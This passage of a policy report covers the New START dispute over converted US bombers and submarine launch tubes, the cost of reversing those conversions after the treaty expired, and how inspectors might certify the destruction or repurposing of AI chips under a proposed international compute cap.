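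The United States could have added more warheads than that to missiles it was openly deploying. In September 2017 its deployed Tridents alone had room for another 751. Podvig told a reader that the dispute did not matter much militarily because the United States could add many warheads with or without the converted tubes. It mattered more as an obstacle to extending the treaty.

### The extension and the suspension

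In February 2021, soon after President Biden took office, the two governments extended New START for five years without resolving the dispute. Semenov writes that Russia still had concerns about the American procedures but chose not to endanger the talks by raising additional issues. Russia had said in 2018 that these questions had to be settled first, but it evidently preferred a treaty with the disputed conversions to no treaty.

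Russia repeated the complaint when relations collapsed over the war in Ukraine. In early February 2023 the United States accused Russia of failing to comply with New START by refusing inspections and not rescheduling a commission meeting. Russia's Foreign Ministry replied in its *Foreign Ministry statement regarding the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2023) that Washington should first deal with its "illegitimate exclusion" of more than 100 weapons. It called this extremely important in a treaty that "specified the balance of such armaments to within one weapon".

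Russia suspended its participation on 21 February. In a statement on the decision, published by Seawaves, it called the exclusion a "clear and direct violation". It also declared the United States in "material breach" (Bugos 2023, *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*). In treaty law, a material breach is a violation serious enough to let the other party suspend its own obligations. New START had no provision for suspension, which may explain why Russia chose the term.

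The conversions were probably not the main reason for the suspension. Bugos describes Putin's main grievance as the Western aim of inflicting a "strategic defeat" on Russia in Ukraine, and quotes the analyst Andrey Baklitskiy, who called the suspension "a political decision". The facts about the tubes and bombers had barely changed since 2018. Russia also promised to stay within the treaty's numerical limits, which would have been unlikely if it believed the United States had gained a dangerous advantage by exceeding them.

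### What might have settled the matter

The United States made at least two offers before the end of 2018. One was a written, cabinet-level declaration that it did not intend to make the converted B-52Hs nuclear-capable again, close to the goodwill statement that the Russian research center had proposed some twenty years earlier. The other was a closer look at the steel plates sealing the submarine tubes. In their letter, the Russian officials called these offers "a step in the right direction" but asked for additional measures.

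Russia understandably wanted more. A declaration is easy to make, and a later administration could reverse it. Inspecting the plate more closely might show how firmly it was attached, but not how long a shipyard would need to remove it.

Another possibility was more frequent viewings. The Russian officials said they were open to additional inspections (Pawlyk 2019, *Russia Claims US Violating Treaty Over 'Unverified' B-52 Bombers, Missiles*), and START II's extra yearly visits to converted silos would have provided a model. The United States would have had to pay for hosting the visits, keep submarines in port for them and protect secrets on board. The two sides would also have needed a new right to inspect converted bombers at bases with nuclear ones. The burden would have been fairly small, but the visits would have reassured Russia only as long as inspectors could travel.

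The two governments may have come close to settling the question of the tubes this way. *Russia officially suspends New START treaty, State spox says* (Leone, 2023) reports that Mallory Stewart, the State Department's assistant secretary for arms control, said in February 2023 that the two sides had worked out a "transparency and confidence building measure". She said Russia only needed to inspect the launchers to confirm that the measure met its concerns. This is only the American account, and Stewart did not describe the measure. Because inspections were halted, Russia never checked it.

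The two sides could also have agreed on a list of critical components for each type of tube and bomber, since the protocol does not define them. With a precise list, inspectors would have known what to look for, and some of the ambiguity would have been removed. This would have required little beyond negotiating time and the disclosure of some design details. But it would not have made a conversion harder to reverse, because the Navy and Air Force would still have needed the same parts for their remaining nuclear submarines and bombers.

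Shrinking the tubes would have answered Russia's objection more fully. The United States deploys only one type of SLBM, the Trident II, so a concrete plug at the bottom of each tube, or an insert like START II's ring, could have been enough to keep it out. But the Navy would have had to reopen 56 tubes it had finished converting in 2017 and adjust the ballast of 14 submarines for the added weight. It also could not have used those tubes again without major work.

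Finally, the United States could have narrowed the dispute by cutting up its 12 stored B-52Hs and filling its 50 empty "warm" silos with gravel. This would have lowered Russia's count from 901 to 839 without touching a submarine or a flying bomber. Crews already had practice at both jobs, but the Air Force would have lost a reserve it had chosen to keep.

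## What it took to undo the conversions after New START ended

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the United States free to reopen its sealed Trident tubes and put the nuclear equipment back into its converted B-52Hs. The old argument over whether crews could undo this work became a practical question of how much it would cost and how long it would take. The Air Force had already estimated the cost for the bombers, but the Navy has published no similar estimate for the tubes.

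### The price of restoring a B-52H

In the summer of 2024, the Air Force estimated that it could restore nuclear capability to about 30 B-52Hs by 2029 for $4.5 million, or roughly $150,000 per aircraft (Albon, *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million*, 2024). Brian Knight, a senior official in the B-52 program office, said the Air Force could start within a month of the treaty's expiry. He would not describe the work in detail but told reporters that "we know how to do it and it's relatively easy."

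The Air Force would spend most of that time waiting for the bombers to come in for their regular overhauls, when it expected to do the work. It converted 41 bombers in less than two years between 2015 and 2017, so it hardly needs three years of labor to restore 30. Brigadier General Erik Quigley, who ran the bomber programs, said the Air Force usually sets the overhaul schedule two years ahead. In an emergency, it could presumably call the bombers in sooner and accept the disruption.

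Adam Smith, the top Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, said undoing the conversions would cost "a great deal of money" and add to the expense of keeping the B-52 flying until 2050. But Mark Gunzinger, a former B-52 pilot at the Mitchell Institute, an air-power think tank, thought the wiring was probably still in place and that mechanics could reinstall the missing parts without much difficulty, according to TWZ.

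On the price, Gunzinger's view looks closer to the truth. Smith spoke some weeks before the Air Force gave its figure, and $4.5 million is tiny beside the $48.6 billion that the Pentagon's inspector general expected twelve other B-52H upgrades to cost, a total given in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Programs* (2026). The estimate could be several times too low and still be small. (It is also unclear whether it includes training the crews and certifying the aircraft.)

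Smith's worry about disrupting the other upgrades has held up better. General Stephen Davis, the head of Air Force Global Strike Command, described a badly strained fleet in written testimony to the Senate, *FY27 Posture for Department of War Nuclear Forces* (2026). Only 53 percent of B-52s were available, which was still a ten-year high. More aircraft were in overhaul than the command could spare, and another eight were in testing. Mechanics had recently stripped parts from six bombers to support a single mission. This shortage of working B-52s gives the Air Force a reason to put off even an easy modification.

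### What Congress allowed

Some members of Congress wanted to require the Air Force to undo the conversions. In the House, Pfluger's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 118–36* proposed that the Air Force begin no later than 30 days after New START expired. The Senate Armed Services Committee also recommended directing the Air Force to start the work.

The final defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, which President Biden signed in December 2024, dropped the order to restore the bombers and let the executive branch decide whether to do so once the treaty had ended. *Defense Policy Bill Sets Stage for Nuclear Expansion* (Liang, 2025) reports that the act also added $4.5 million for the restoration. An authorization act recommends spending levels, but Congress provides most of the money in separate appropriations acts, so the $4.5 million figure does not prove that anyone spent the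 money.

Liang's figure of 40 bombers probably includes the converted aircraft in storage. Those would cost far more than $150,000 each to bring back, because the Air Force would first have to make them airworthy. That took well over a year for each of the two it brought back earlier.

A year later Congress asked for reports but did not order the work. In 2023 a congressional commission had advised the Pentagon to plan for restoring some B-52Hs and opening the sealed tubes on Ohio-class submarines. The defense act for fiscal 2026 requires yearly briefings on how the Pentagon is carrying out that advice and withholds certain funds until the briefings begin, according to Liang's *U.S. Congress Ups Nuclear Arms Spending, Tightens Oversight* (2026).

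### The bombers and tubes since February 2026

The United States and Russia made no formal agreement to keep the weapons as they were. President Putin had proposed that both sides observe the old limits for another year. On the day the treaty expired, President Trump called for a new treaty instead of an extension, and the White House press secretary knew of no temporary deal, according to TWZ's *What The Sunset Of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean*. Since then, the United States has had no legal obligation to keep its conversions in place.

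Even so, the government does not seem to have announced restoring any bomber. Shortly after the treaty expired, a spokesperson for Global Strike Command told TWZ that the command could convert the whole B-52 fleet "if directed by the President". The spokesperson also declined to comment on the command's force posture, so the Air Force might not announce a restoration if it carried one out.

Davis discussed the B-52H at length in April without mentioning the conversions. In May the Arms Control Association still listed 46 nuclear-capable B-52Hs, the same as before New START expired, although it gives 42 elsewhere on the same page. The total of 76 in service may be out of date, since a deadly crash interrupted tests of the bomber's new radar (Novelly, *Air Force will resume B-52 radar testing with second bomber*, 2026).

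Sputnik Brasil's *EUA dependem de B-52s envelhecidos enquanto Força Aérea luta* (2026) linked a US campaign to make more B-52s ready for service to a wider nuclear role for the fleet. Sputnik belongs to the Russian state, which has complained about these bombers for years, so the claim needs better support.

The sealed tubes also appear to have stayed shut, at least at first. In March 2026 Admiral Richard Correll, the head of U.S. Strategic Command, told senators that the Navy had 14 Ohio-class submarines with 20 tubes each, according to Defense One's *More Columbia-class submarines?* (2026). That makes 280 tubes, the same total as under the treaty. Correll wanted more capacity at sea, but spoke of getting it by building more of the new Columbia-class submarines.

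Vice Admiral Johnny Wolfe, who ran the Navy's Trident program, had been more explicit the year before. In *FY 2026 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities*, Wolfe (2025) said each submarine had 20 operational tubes "in accordance with the New START Treaty". He left out both the number and the treaty in the matching passage of the next year's testimony, perhaps only because the treaty had ended.

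The budget could still contain money for either job, since public accounts of it focus on large programs and could easily leave out a few million dollars for bombers or tubes. *U.S. Defense Spending Rises by More Than 17 Percent* (Liang and Flatoff, 2026) reports that a separate budget law in 2025 gave the Pentagon another $152.3 billion, and that the Pentagon said in February 2026 it would spend all of that money by the end of the fiscal year. Some of it may be for the tubes.

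In April the Pentagon was also studying how many bombers it needed, and Correll was helping to lead a review of nuclear strategy, according to a witness in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Energy's Atomic Energy Defense Activities* (2026). The president may be waiting for the results before deciding what to do with the converted weapons, or may have decided in secret.

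### What it would take to reopen a Trident tube

Nobody outside the government knows the price of reopening a tube. On the day the treaty expired, TWZ called the effort required "unclear". The main steps follow from what the Navy is thought to have removed and from how it runs its submarines:

- **Components.** The Navy needs a gas generator for each tube, along with anything else it took out. It already maintains the same equipment for 280 working tubes.
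- **Hatch work.** Crews have to unbolt the cover or plate, then check that the hatch opens properly and keeps the sea out.
- **A missile.** Each tube needs a Trident II from the existing stock.
- **Warheads.** The Navy has to take these from storage or from other missiles.
- **Certification.** The Navy has to test the tube with the submarine's launch system and show that the crew can operate it safely.
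- **Time in port.** The submarine has to spend time at one of the two bases that load Tridents, in Georgia and Washington State.

The first two steps are probably not very hard. The Navy disabled the tubes on nine submarines in a single winter, and putting a gas generator back should not take much longer than removing it. But parts unused since 2017 may need repair, and the Navy would have to fit the work around patrols.

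The supply of missiles is a firmer limit. Wolfe (2026), in *FY 2027 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities*, told a House subcommittee in April that building more of the current Tridents was "not practical" because some parts are obsolete and too few suppliers remain, and expected the next version only in 2039. Until then, missiles for reopened tubes must come from the existing stock, which also supplies test flights and will fill the first eight Columbia submarines. The United States and Britain also draw some of their Tridents from a shared pool.

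The Navy had enough spare Tridents in 2019 to fill the 56 tubes, and it probably still does. Wolfe also said the Navy's facilities can now process more missiles than before. That would help with reopened tubes, though Wolfe did not connect the two.

The Navy would not be able to use the tubes for long, because the Ohio submarines reach the end of their planned lives at a rate of about one a year between 2027 and 2040. The Navy intends to give at least one of them extra shipyard work so that it can serve longer, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Chief of Naval ops details new Ohio SSBN extension strategy* (2026).

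### Restoring a launcher and arming it

The $150,000 for a B-52H covers restoring the aircraft's ability to use nuclear weapons, but not the weapons, which the Air Force is short of.

The AGM-86B cruise missile is now the only type of nuclear weapon the B-52H carries, and each bomber can take up to 20. The Arms Control Association puts the remaining stock at roughly 500, while the 46 bombers that kept their nuclear role have room for 920. Restoring that role to another 30 bombers would therefore not let the Air Force launch more missiles, although it would give commanders more aircraft to choose from. For now, the missile shortage also means that the converted weapons could not carry as many warheads as Russia's worst-case figure assumes.

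A new cruise missile, the Long Range Standoff weapon, will ease the shortage. The Air Force wants more than 1,000 of them, for at least $18.3 billion without the warheads, and plans to have the first in service by 2030. At about $18 million each, 20 missiles cost around $366 million, more than 2,000 times as much as restoring the bomber that carries them. The Air Force is buying the missiles anyway, so they don't add to the cost of reconversion, but their cost explains why there is little hurry to restore bombers before the missiles arrive.

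More warheads are available for the tubes. The Arms Control Association counts about 1,900 for the Trident. Some 220 deployed missiles with four or five warheads each would use 1,100 at most, leaving at least 800. Fully arming the 56 tubes would take 448.

However, the Navy could put most of those spare warheads on missiles it already deploys, so reopening tubes would not be the quickest way to enlarge the force. Reopened tubes would spread the warheads over more missiles, which gives planners more flexibility in choosing targets.

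### Replacing what crews destroyed

An eliminated weapon is much harder to bring back than a converted one, and the owner would usually build a new one instead. The United States no longer builds B-52s. Its next nuclear bomber, the B-21, costs about $860 million per aircraft by the Arms Control Association's count, some 5,700 times the price of restoring a B-52H. The B-21 is a stealth aircraft that can do things a B-52 cannot, but even a much cheaper new bomber would cost hundreds of times more than the restoration.

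Submarines cost even more. The Navy expects to pay $146 billion for the Columbia class. If that buys 12 boats with 16 tubes each, each submarine costs about $12 billion, or $760 million per tube. A country that had cut the missile section out of a submarine under START I would have to pay a similar amount for a new one or make a very large repair.

The Air Force's new silos seem like a good guide to the cost of replacing a destroyed one. The Air Force plans to build 450 silos for the Sentinel, the missile that will replace the Minuteman III, and may buy land for 120 of them, as Hadley reported in *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* (2026). The last full estimate for the program was $141 billion in 2020 dollars, or $313 million per silo.

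That figure is far too high to use for a silo alone, because the $141 billion also pays for more than 650 missiles, command centers, and communications. The estimate is also out of date because it predates the Air Force's 2025 decision to dig new silos instead of reusing old ones. An official told the Senate in April 2026 that a new estimate would be complete that summer, but even the updated total would have to be broken down to get a price per silo.

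The decision to dig new silos is more informative. The Air Force found that many of its working Minuteman silos were too old or too expensive to upgrade. If it does not want to reuse a silo it has maintained for 55 years, it is unlikely to want one it stopped using years ago and filled with gravel. Some of the difficulty of reversing an elimination is therefore due to the silo's age, and a recently built silo filled with gravel might well be worth clearing out.

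### Ranking the procedures by reversal cost

Between great powers, the money needed to reverse a conversion matters less than the time it takes or how visible the work is. Current American nuclear programs will cost at least $1.7 trillion, and a government spending that much would not give up a useful bomber to save $150,000.

Time matters more, because it gives the other side a chance to respond, but only if the other side can see the work. Six months of digging in an open field gives nearly six months' warning, while a two-year project inside a closed hangar may give none.

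The table ranks the procedures from easiest to hardest to reverse. Except for the B-52H, the ranking is based on the physical work involved, because no government has published the cost of reversing them.

| Procedure | Money to reverse | Time | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-52H: remove switch and cap wires | About $150,000 | Start within a month; some 30 aircraft in about three years | Low until new antennas appear |
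| Trident tube: remove gas generator and seal | Not public, probably modest | Probably one stay in port | Low |
| B-1B: cut wires, alter attachments, destroy pylons | New wiring and pylons | Probably a year or more | Moderate |
| Submarine tube: remove hatches and fairings | New hatches and fairings, fitted in a shipyard | Probably a year or more | High |
| Trident tubes rebuilt for Tomahawks | Major shipyard work and the loss of a conventional warship | Years | High |
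| Silo: fill with gravel | Clearing and re-equipping the shaft | Many months | High |
| Silo: dig out or blow up | The same, plus rebuilding the top | A year or more | High |
| Bomber: cut through the airframe | Major repair, or about $860 million for a B-21 | Years | Moderate to high |
| Submarine: cut out the missile section | Major rebuilding, or about $12 billion for a new boat | Many years | Very high |

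The order of the first two rows is a guess, as are the exact positions of the rebuilt submarines and the filled silos. The gap between the top two rows and the rest is much more certain, because in both cases crews left the main structure intact and the owner still stocked the missing parts for other bombers and submarines. The Air Force removed both advantages when it converted the B-1B, yet the aircraft still flies conventional missions, so a conversion did not have to be easy to undo for the weapon to stay in service.

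The 50 "warm" silos would be easier to return to service than anything in the table, because crews only have to put a missile back. New START sensibly kept them in the count. Congress has since made the reserve permanent. The defense act for fiscal 2026 requires 150 launch sites at each of the three missile bases, or 450 sites for a minimum of 400 missiles.

### What the evidence means for Russia's objection

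Russia was right that American mechanics could reverse the B-52H conversion. An Air Force official said so publicly while the treaty was still in force. A bomber that can be restored for only $150,000 is still a reserve, and the negotiators wanted the limit of 800 to restrict reserves.

This doesn't prove that the United States broke the treaty. New START did not require conversions to outlast it. A reconversion before 5 February 2026 would have been a clear breach, but there is no public sign of one. The Air Force planned to begin only after the treaty expired, and Congress permitted the work on the same terms.

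The low cost of undoing the conversions somewhat weakens the American case on the bombers. If "incapable" meant more than lacking a few parts when inspected, the converted B-52H fit the term poorly. But the negotiators left the meaning open in 2010, and a cost estimate from 2024 can't settle it.

The apparent lack of reconversions since the treaty expired doesn't prove Russia wrong about how reversible the conversions were. The Air Force had crowded overhaul depots and too few cruise missiles, and the president may not have given the order. None of these reasons relates to how mechanics had altered the bombers. Russia's claim that the Navy could quickly make the launch tubes work again remains plausible, but the Navy has not published the costs or timetable needed to test it.

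## Certifying that AI chips have been destroyed

Nobody can repair a shredded AI chip, so it should be easier to certify than a converted B-52H, which mechanics can restore for about $150,000. But inspectors would have to know that the shredded chip was real, and the owner might be able to buy a replacement the next day.

### What a compute cap would count

A compute cap could limit the number of AI chips, their total computing capacity, or the computation used to train an AI model. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four set numerical thresholds, and three of these cover both training and capacity.

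Researchers measure the computation used in training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications that a chip performs. They measure computing capacity in operations per second, often relative to the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip that performs about 990 trillion a second.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a full draft agreement written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. The draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s to be in a declared, monitored facility. A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest allowed outside such a facility, would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

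The unit a cap uses determines what an owner gains by scrapping a chip. If the cap counted chips, an owner could gain computing power by replacing old chips with the same number of faster ones. A cap on total computing power would let an owner that scrapped 1,000 H100s add only 200 chips that were five times as fast.

A cap on training would also need a rule for scrapped chips, although destroying a chip does not change how much training has taken place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which a data center accounts for what its chips have been doing and shows that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a prohibited training run. If an owner reports a chip as destroyed but keeps it running, the accounting omits that chip's hours.

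Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than looking for secret data centers. Developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites, so a small data center may be part of a large project. Chips also come from very few factories. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could count the chips in data centers. MIRI's *Summary* of the report compares this to inspections under START.

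### No cap between states is in force

No compute cap exists between states, and the latest talks between the United States and China did not produce one. In September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). They also planned to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

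Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He did not mention any limit on the number or use of chips.

The United States restricts which chips Chinese companies can buy, and it tightened those rules the same week. These export controls limit sales but don't cap the total a country may own. A Chinese company that destroyed its old chips would not earn the right to buy new ones, so it has no reason to prove that it destroyed them.

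### What the proposals say about unwanted and hidden chips

Under the MIRI draft, each country would have 120 days to move its larger clusters into declared facilities and register them. The register would list each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, and their serial numbers where available. Countries would update it at least every 90 days. Before moving a chip, they would give 14 days' notice and wait for approval from the agreement's technical body.

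Broken and surplus chips would "continue to be treated as functional chips" until that body had arranged to certify their destruction. New START treated empty silos in much the same way. Chip owners would not be allowed to destroy chips without oversight, which makes sense because they could otherwise move a chip to a secret site and claim to have scrapped it.

The draft also prohibits owners from salvaging or reselling components without permission. This is stricter than START I, which let owners keep a missile's guidance electronics and a bomber's engines.

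Scher and colleagues give less detail about destruction than START I, which specified how many centimeters to cut off a truck. Their article on consolidating chips requires an approved method and a destruction certificate, but leaves the details to an unwritten annex. It does not specify which parts of a chip to destroy, how small the pieces should be, or how inspectors should check that a chip is genuine.

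The omission is understandable, since the MIRI draft would keep most chips in use under monitoring. Scher and colleagues considered destroying all of them. They think that if countries also dismantled the factories, a government that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. But they decided the extra warning time was not clearly worth losing the benefits of existing AI.

Other proposals have more to say about finding and monitoring chips:

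- The 2025 version of Scher and Thiergart's report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), includes a register in which owners list their chips and where they keep them.
- Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat the search for hidden data centers as a separate task from checking declared ones. They suggest whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence.
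- Koopmanschap and Barten write that inspectors would bring hidden chips under monitoring or dismantle them, but leave the details to later work.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) mentions destroying chips as part of an audit, rather than to remove them from use. It cites an auditing framework whose highest level includes destructive tests on samples of hardware, which the framework's developers consider not yet feasible. The paper rates ordinary physical inspections as possible now, though labor-intensive.

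### A procedure on the treaty pattern

START I's rules for mobile missiles, which required inspectors to identify each missile before crews destroyed it, are a good starting point, because mobile missiles, like chips, are easy to move and hide. A similar procedure for chips might have six steps:

1. The owner declares the chips by serial number and model, and gives notice of the place and date of destruction.
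2. Inspectors check the serial numbers against the register and seal the chips in a storage room.
3. Inspectors switch on the chips, or a random sample of them, to confirm that they are genuine and working.
4. Workers crush or shred the processors and memory while inspectors watch.
5. Inspectors weigh and examine the remains before a recycler takes them.
6. The technical body issues a certificate and removes the serial numbers from the register, and only then does the owner's total fall.

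Checking that the item is genuine would take far more effort than it did under the nuclear treaties. Building a convincing fake B-52 would be difficult, but smugglers may already have fooled inspectors with fake servers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro.

According to the charges, the men conspired to smuggle chips to China. The scheme included replacing missing servers with non-working replicas that carried the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

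In a destruction program, shredding the replicas would destroy most of the evidence of the fraud. Inspectors who had doubts about a silo could return years later to look at the gravel, but with chips they would have to settle any doubts before the shredding began.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking serial numbers first, then powering on each chip to verify its identity. Advanced AI chips contain a unique cryptographic key that they can use to answer a challenge. This process, called attestation, would expose an owner who had put a new chip's label on an obsolete one. Scher and Thiergart warn that a capable state might extract the key and use it to impersonate the chip elsewhere. Inspectors should therefore also run a demanding calculation and check that the hardware performs it at the right speed.

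Broken chips are harder to check because they may not respond. Inspectors could X-ray them or open a few, and compare the number of broken chips with the usual failure rate. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, which replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. At that rate, an owner of 100,000 chips would have about 450 failures a year, so a claim of 10,000 would warrant further inspection. The benchmark is rough, since it rests on about five replacements a year at one site.

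Inspectors would ideally watch the shredding in person. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections as more effective than video, which an owner could fake with AI. If inspectors had to rely on cameras, they could place each one in view of another, which would record any tampering.

Secrecy should be less of an obstacle here than it was at shipyards. High-bandwidth memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so inspectors could learn little from an unplugged chip about the AI models it ran. The owner could remove storage drives before inspectors arrived.

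### Which part to destroy

The term "AI chip" usually refers to a package on a circuit board. The package contains the processor die, which is a thin piece of silicon with the main circuits, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory next to it. The board supplies power and connects the package to the rest of the server.

The hard-to-replace parts of an AI chip are small, unlike those of a missile or a bomber. Very few companies can make the die or the memory, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging that joins them. Many more can make circuit boards.

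Cutting the board in half would look convincing but might leave the chip usable. If the cut missed the package, a technician could unsolder the package and mount it on a new board. A chip rule equivalent to the treaties' ban on cutting at assembly joints would require breaking the die and every memory stack, which a single crushing blow to the package could probably do.

Existing standards for destroying electronics offer methods, but they are designed to protect data. Guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology include shredding, pulverizing, melting and incinerating storage devices. The US National Security Agency requires solid-state storage that held classified data to be reduced to particles of two millimeters or less. The H100's die covers about eight square centimeters, so a shredder that met this standard would break it into roughly 200 pieces.

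That is much finer than a compute cap needs. A spy might recover data from a fragment of a memory chip, but nobody can compute with a fragment of a processor. A cheaper machine that cracked every die into several pieces would be enough, and inspectors could recognize the larger pieces more easily.

Data-destruction standards also assume that the owner wants the device destroyed. A bank that hires a recycler has no reason to hand over a fake drive and keep the real one, but a chip owner under a compute cap may have a strong reason to try the same trick with its chips. A certificate from a recycler the owner chose would therefore be weak evidence that the chips had been destroyed.

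Inspectors can use the remains as a second check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose methods include tracking declared nuclear material through each facility. Chip inspectors could similarly compare the weight of the boards entering the shredder with that of the scrap coming out, and examine some fragments for the right dies and memory. This would help show that nobody had removed boards along the way. It would be a poor substitute for testing the boards first, because fragments of a chip that was already broken look much like fragments of a working one.

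### How many boards to test

Suppose an owner surrenders 100,000 boards and 1 percent of them, or 1,000, are dummies. Inspectors do not have to test every board to discover the fraud. If they pick one at random, there is a 99 percent chance that it is genuine. The chance that two are both genuine is 0.99 × 0.99, and the chance that all of *n* boards are genuine is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of finding at least one dummy is therefore:

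P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here *p* is the share of dummies and *n* is the number of boards tested. With *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 300, the formula gives 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. To find the number of tests for a chosen level of confidence, inspectors can rearrange it:

n = ln(1 − P) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For 95 percent confidence, this is ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99), or 299 after rounding up.

| Dummies among 100,000 boards | Tests for a 95% chance of finding one | Tests for a 99% chance |
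|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (5%) | 59 | 90 |
| 1,000 (1%) | 299 | 459 |
| 100 (0.1%) | 2,995 | 4,603 |

(The formula assumes that inspectors could draw the same board twice. They would not, so the true numbers are slightly lower.)

The number of tests needed hardly depends on the size of the lot. If 1 percent of a million boards were dummies, about 300 tests would still be enough, though the owner would have kept 10,000 real chips.

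The sample must be random, and the owner must not know in advance which boards inspectors will choose. The test must also detect dummies reliably. If it detected only half of them, 300 tests would have a 78 percent chance of exposing the fraud.

Inspectors would also have to decide how small a fraud they needed to catch. If 1 percent of 100,000 boards were dummies, the owner could have hidden 1,000 H100s. At the efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume, those chips would reach the prohibited 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days, if the owner could link them well. Even 17 hidden chips would exceed the draft's limit for an unmonitored cluster. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of 17 dummies among 100,000 boards, inspectors would have to test about 16,000.

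One solution is to test every board electronically before workers remove it from its server. A data center could run the attestation check on thousands of chips at once, and inspectors could save slower tests, such as X-rays, for a random sample. If inspectors confirm even one dummy, they should extend those slower tests to the whole lot, since an honest owner has no reason to surrender a dummy.

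### Chips that inspectors never see

Sampling provides information only about the boards in the lot. Suppose a company owns 110,000 chips but declares and surrenders 100,000. Inspectors could test every surrendered board and find all of them genuine, while the other 10,000 ran in another building. No formula can correct for this, because the hidden chips have no chance of being picked.

To find them, inspectors would have to compare the register with records of how many chips the factories had made and sold. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace much of the rest, but roughly a million chips, about 5 percent of the total, would still be unaccounted for. That is far more than the number of dummies a sampling plan would be designed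 to catch.

Avellar and Grunewald propose another way to test a register. An inspector could pick a serial number at random and ask the owner to send that chip to a nearby embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. This could reveal that a chip had left its declared location, but it would not detect a chip that had never been on the register.

Satellites can find large data centers, just as they could find silos and bombers. But Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detection becomes much harder below about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-meter container with no distinctive cooling equipment, and 1,000 diverted chips, enough for the 12-day training run, could easily go unnoticed.

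Satellites could not confirm the destruction of AI chips as they could that of the B-52s in the Arizona desert, because a bin of shredded circuit boards could not be identified from orbit, even if it were left outdoors. Inspectors would have to be present, or rely on their cameras, for nearly every step.

Inspectors would also have far more items to check. The United States took more than two years to cut up 39 B-52Gs under New START. If 0.45 percent of 20.2 million AI chips failed each year, owners would have about 91,000 broken chips to dispose of annually, even before they retired any working ones. Inspectors could handle these numbers only in large batches at a few approved sites, whereas START I's inspectors could examine each missile individually.

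### New chips for old

Unlike B-52s, AI chips are still in production, so an owner that can find a seller can replace a destroyed chip. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or roughly $31,000 each, which is what it would cost to reverse the destruction of one. A newer replacement would probably be faster than the chip that was destroyed.

While a cap remained in force, replacement chips would do no harm as long as they were on the register and the total stayed under the limit. But if a country left the agreement, or the agreement expired as New START did, a country with chip factories could start to rebuild its stock, however thoroughly it had destroyed the old one.

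The MIRI draft deals with this in its article on production, which would track new chips from the factory to a declared facility. It would also let the United States and China jointly limit the number of chips made each year. The limit would allow for replacing old chips and modest growth, but not for stockpiling or excess factory capacity.

A limit on AI chip production would be easier to monitor because few factories make the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think that governments could stop production altogether if necessary. But China is building its own chip industry, and Bessent's view that it is "probably many years behind" suggests that production will not always be so concentrated. If a country can make its own chips, a limit on production would do more to slow the rebuilding of its old stock than any rule about how to destroy chips.

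## Certifying that AI chips have been repurposed

Few owners would want to shred a working chip that cost them $31,000. Under a cap on training, they would ask to keep their chips for permitted work, mainly running existing models. The US Air Force similarly wanted to keep its converted B-52Hs for permitted work.

Training a model means adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior. Running a finished model, called inference, leaves the weights unchanged. But both use mostly the same basic arithmetic, and MIRI points out that most chips that run AI can also train it. A conversion would have to block large-scale training without hindering inference.

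The MIRI draft has no procedure for releasing a working chip from oversight, although it ends monitoring of a chip factory once the owner has closed or repurposed it under satisfactory supervision. Chips that run permitted models stay under continuous monitoring, much as START I kept converted bombers under the treaty. This is cautious, but it commits inspectors to watching every large cluster indefinitely. A reliable way to restrict what the chips can do would make that job easier.

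### Limiting the links between chips

Developers train large models on thousands of chips at once. Usually, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and works on different data. After every batch, the groups exchange gradients, the proposed corrections to each weight. Inference doesn't require this exchange, because each group only has to receive the user's input and return the model's output.

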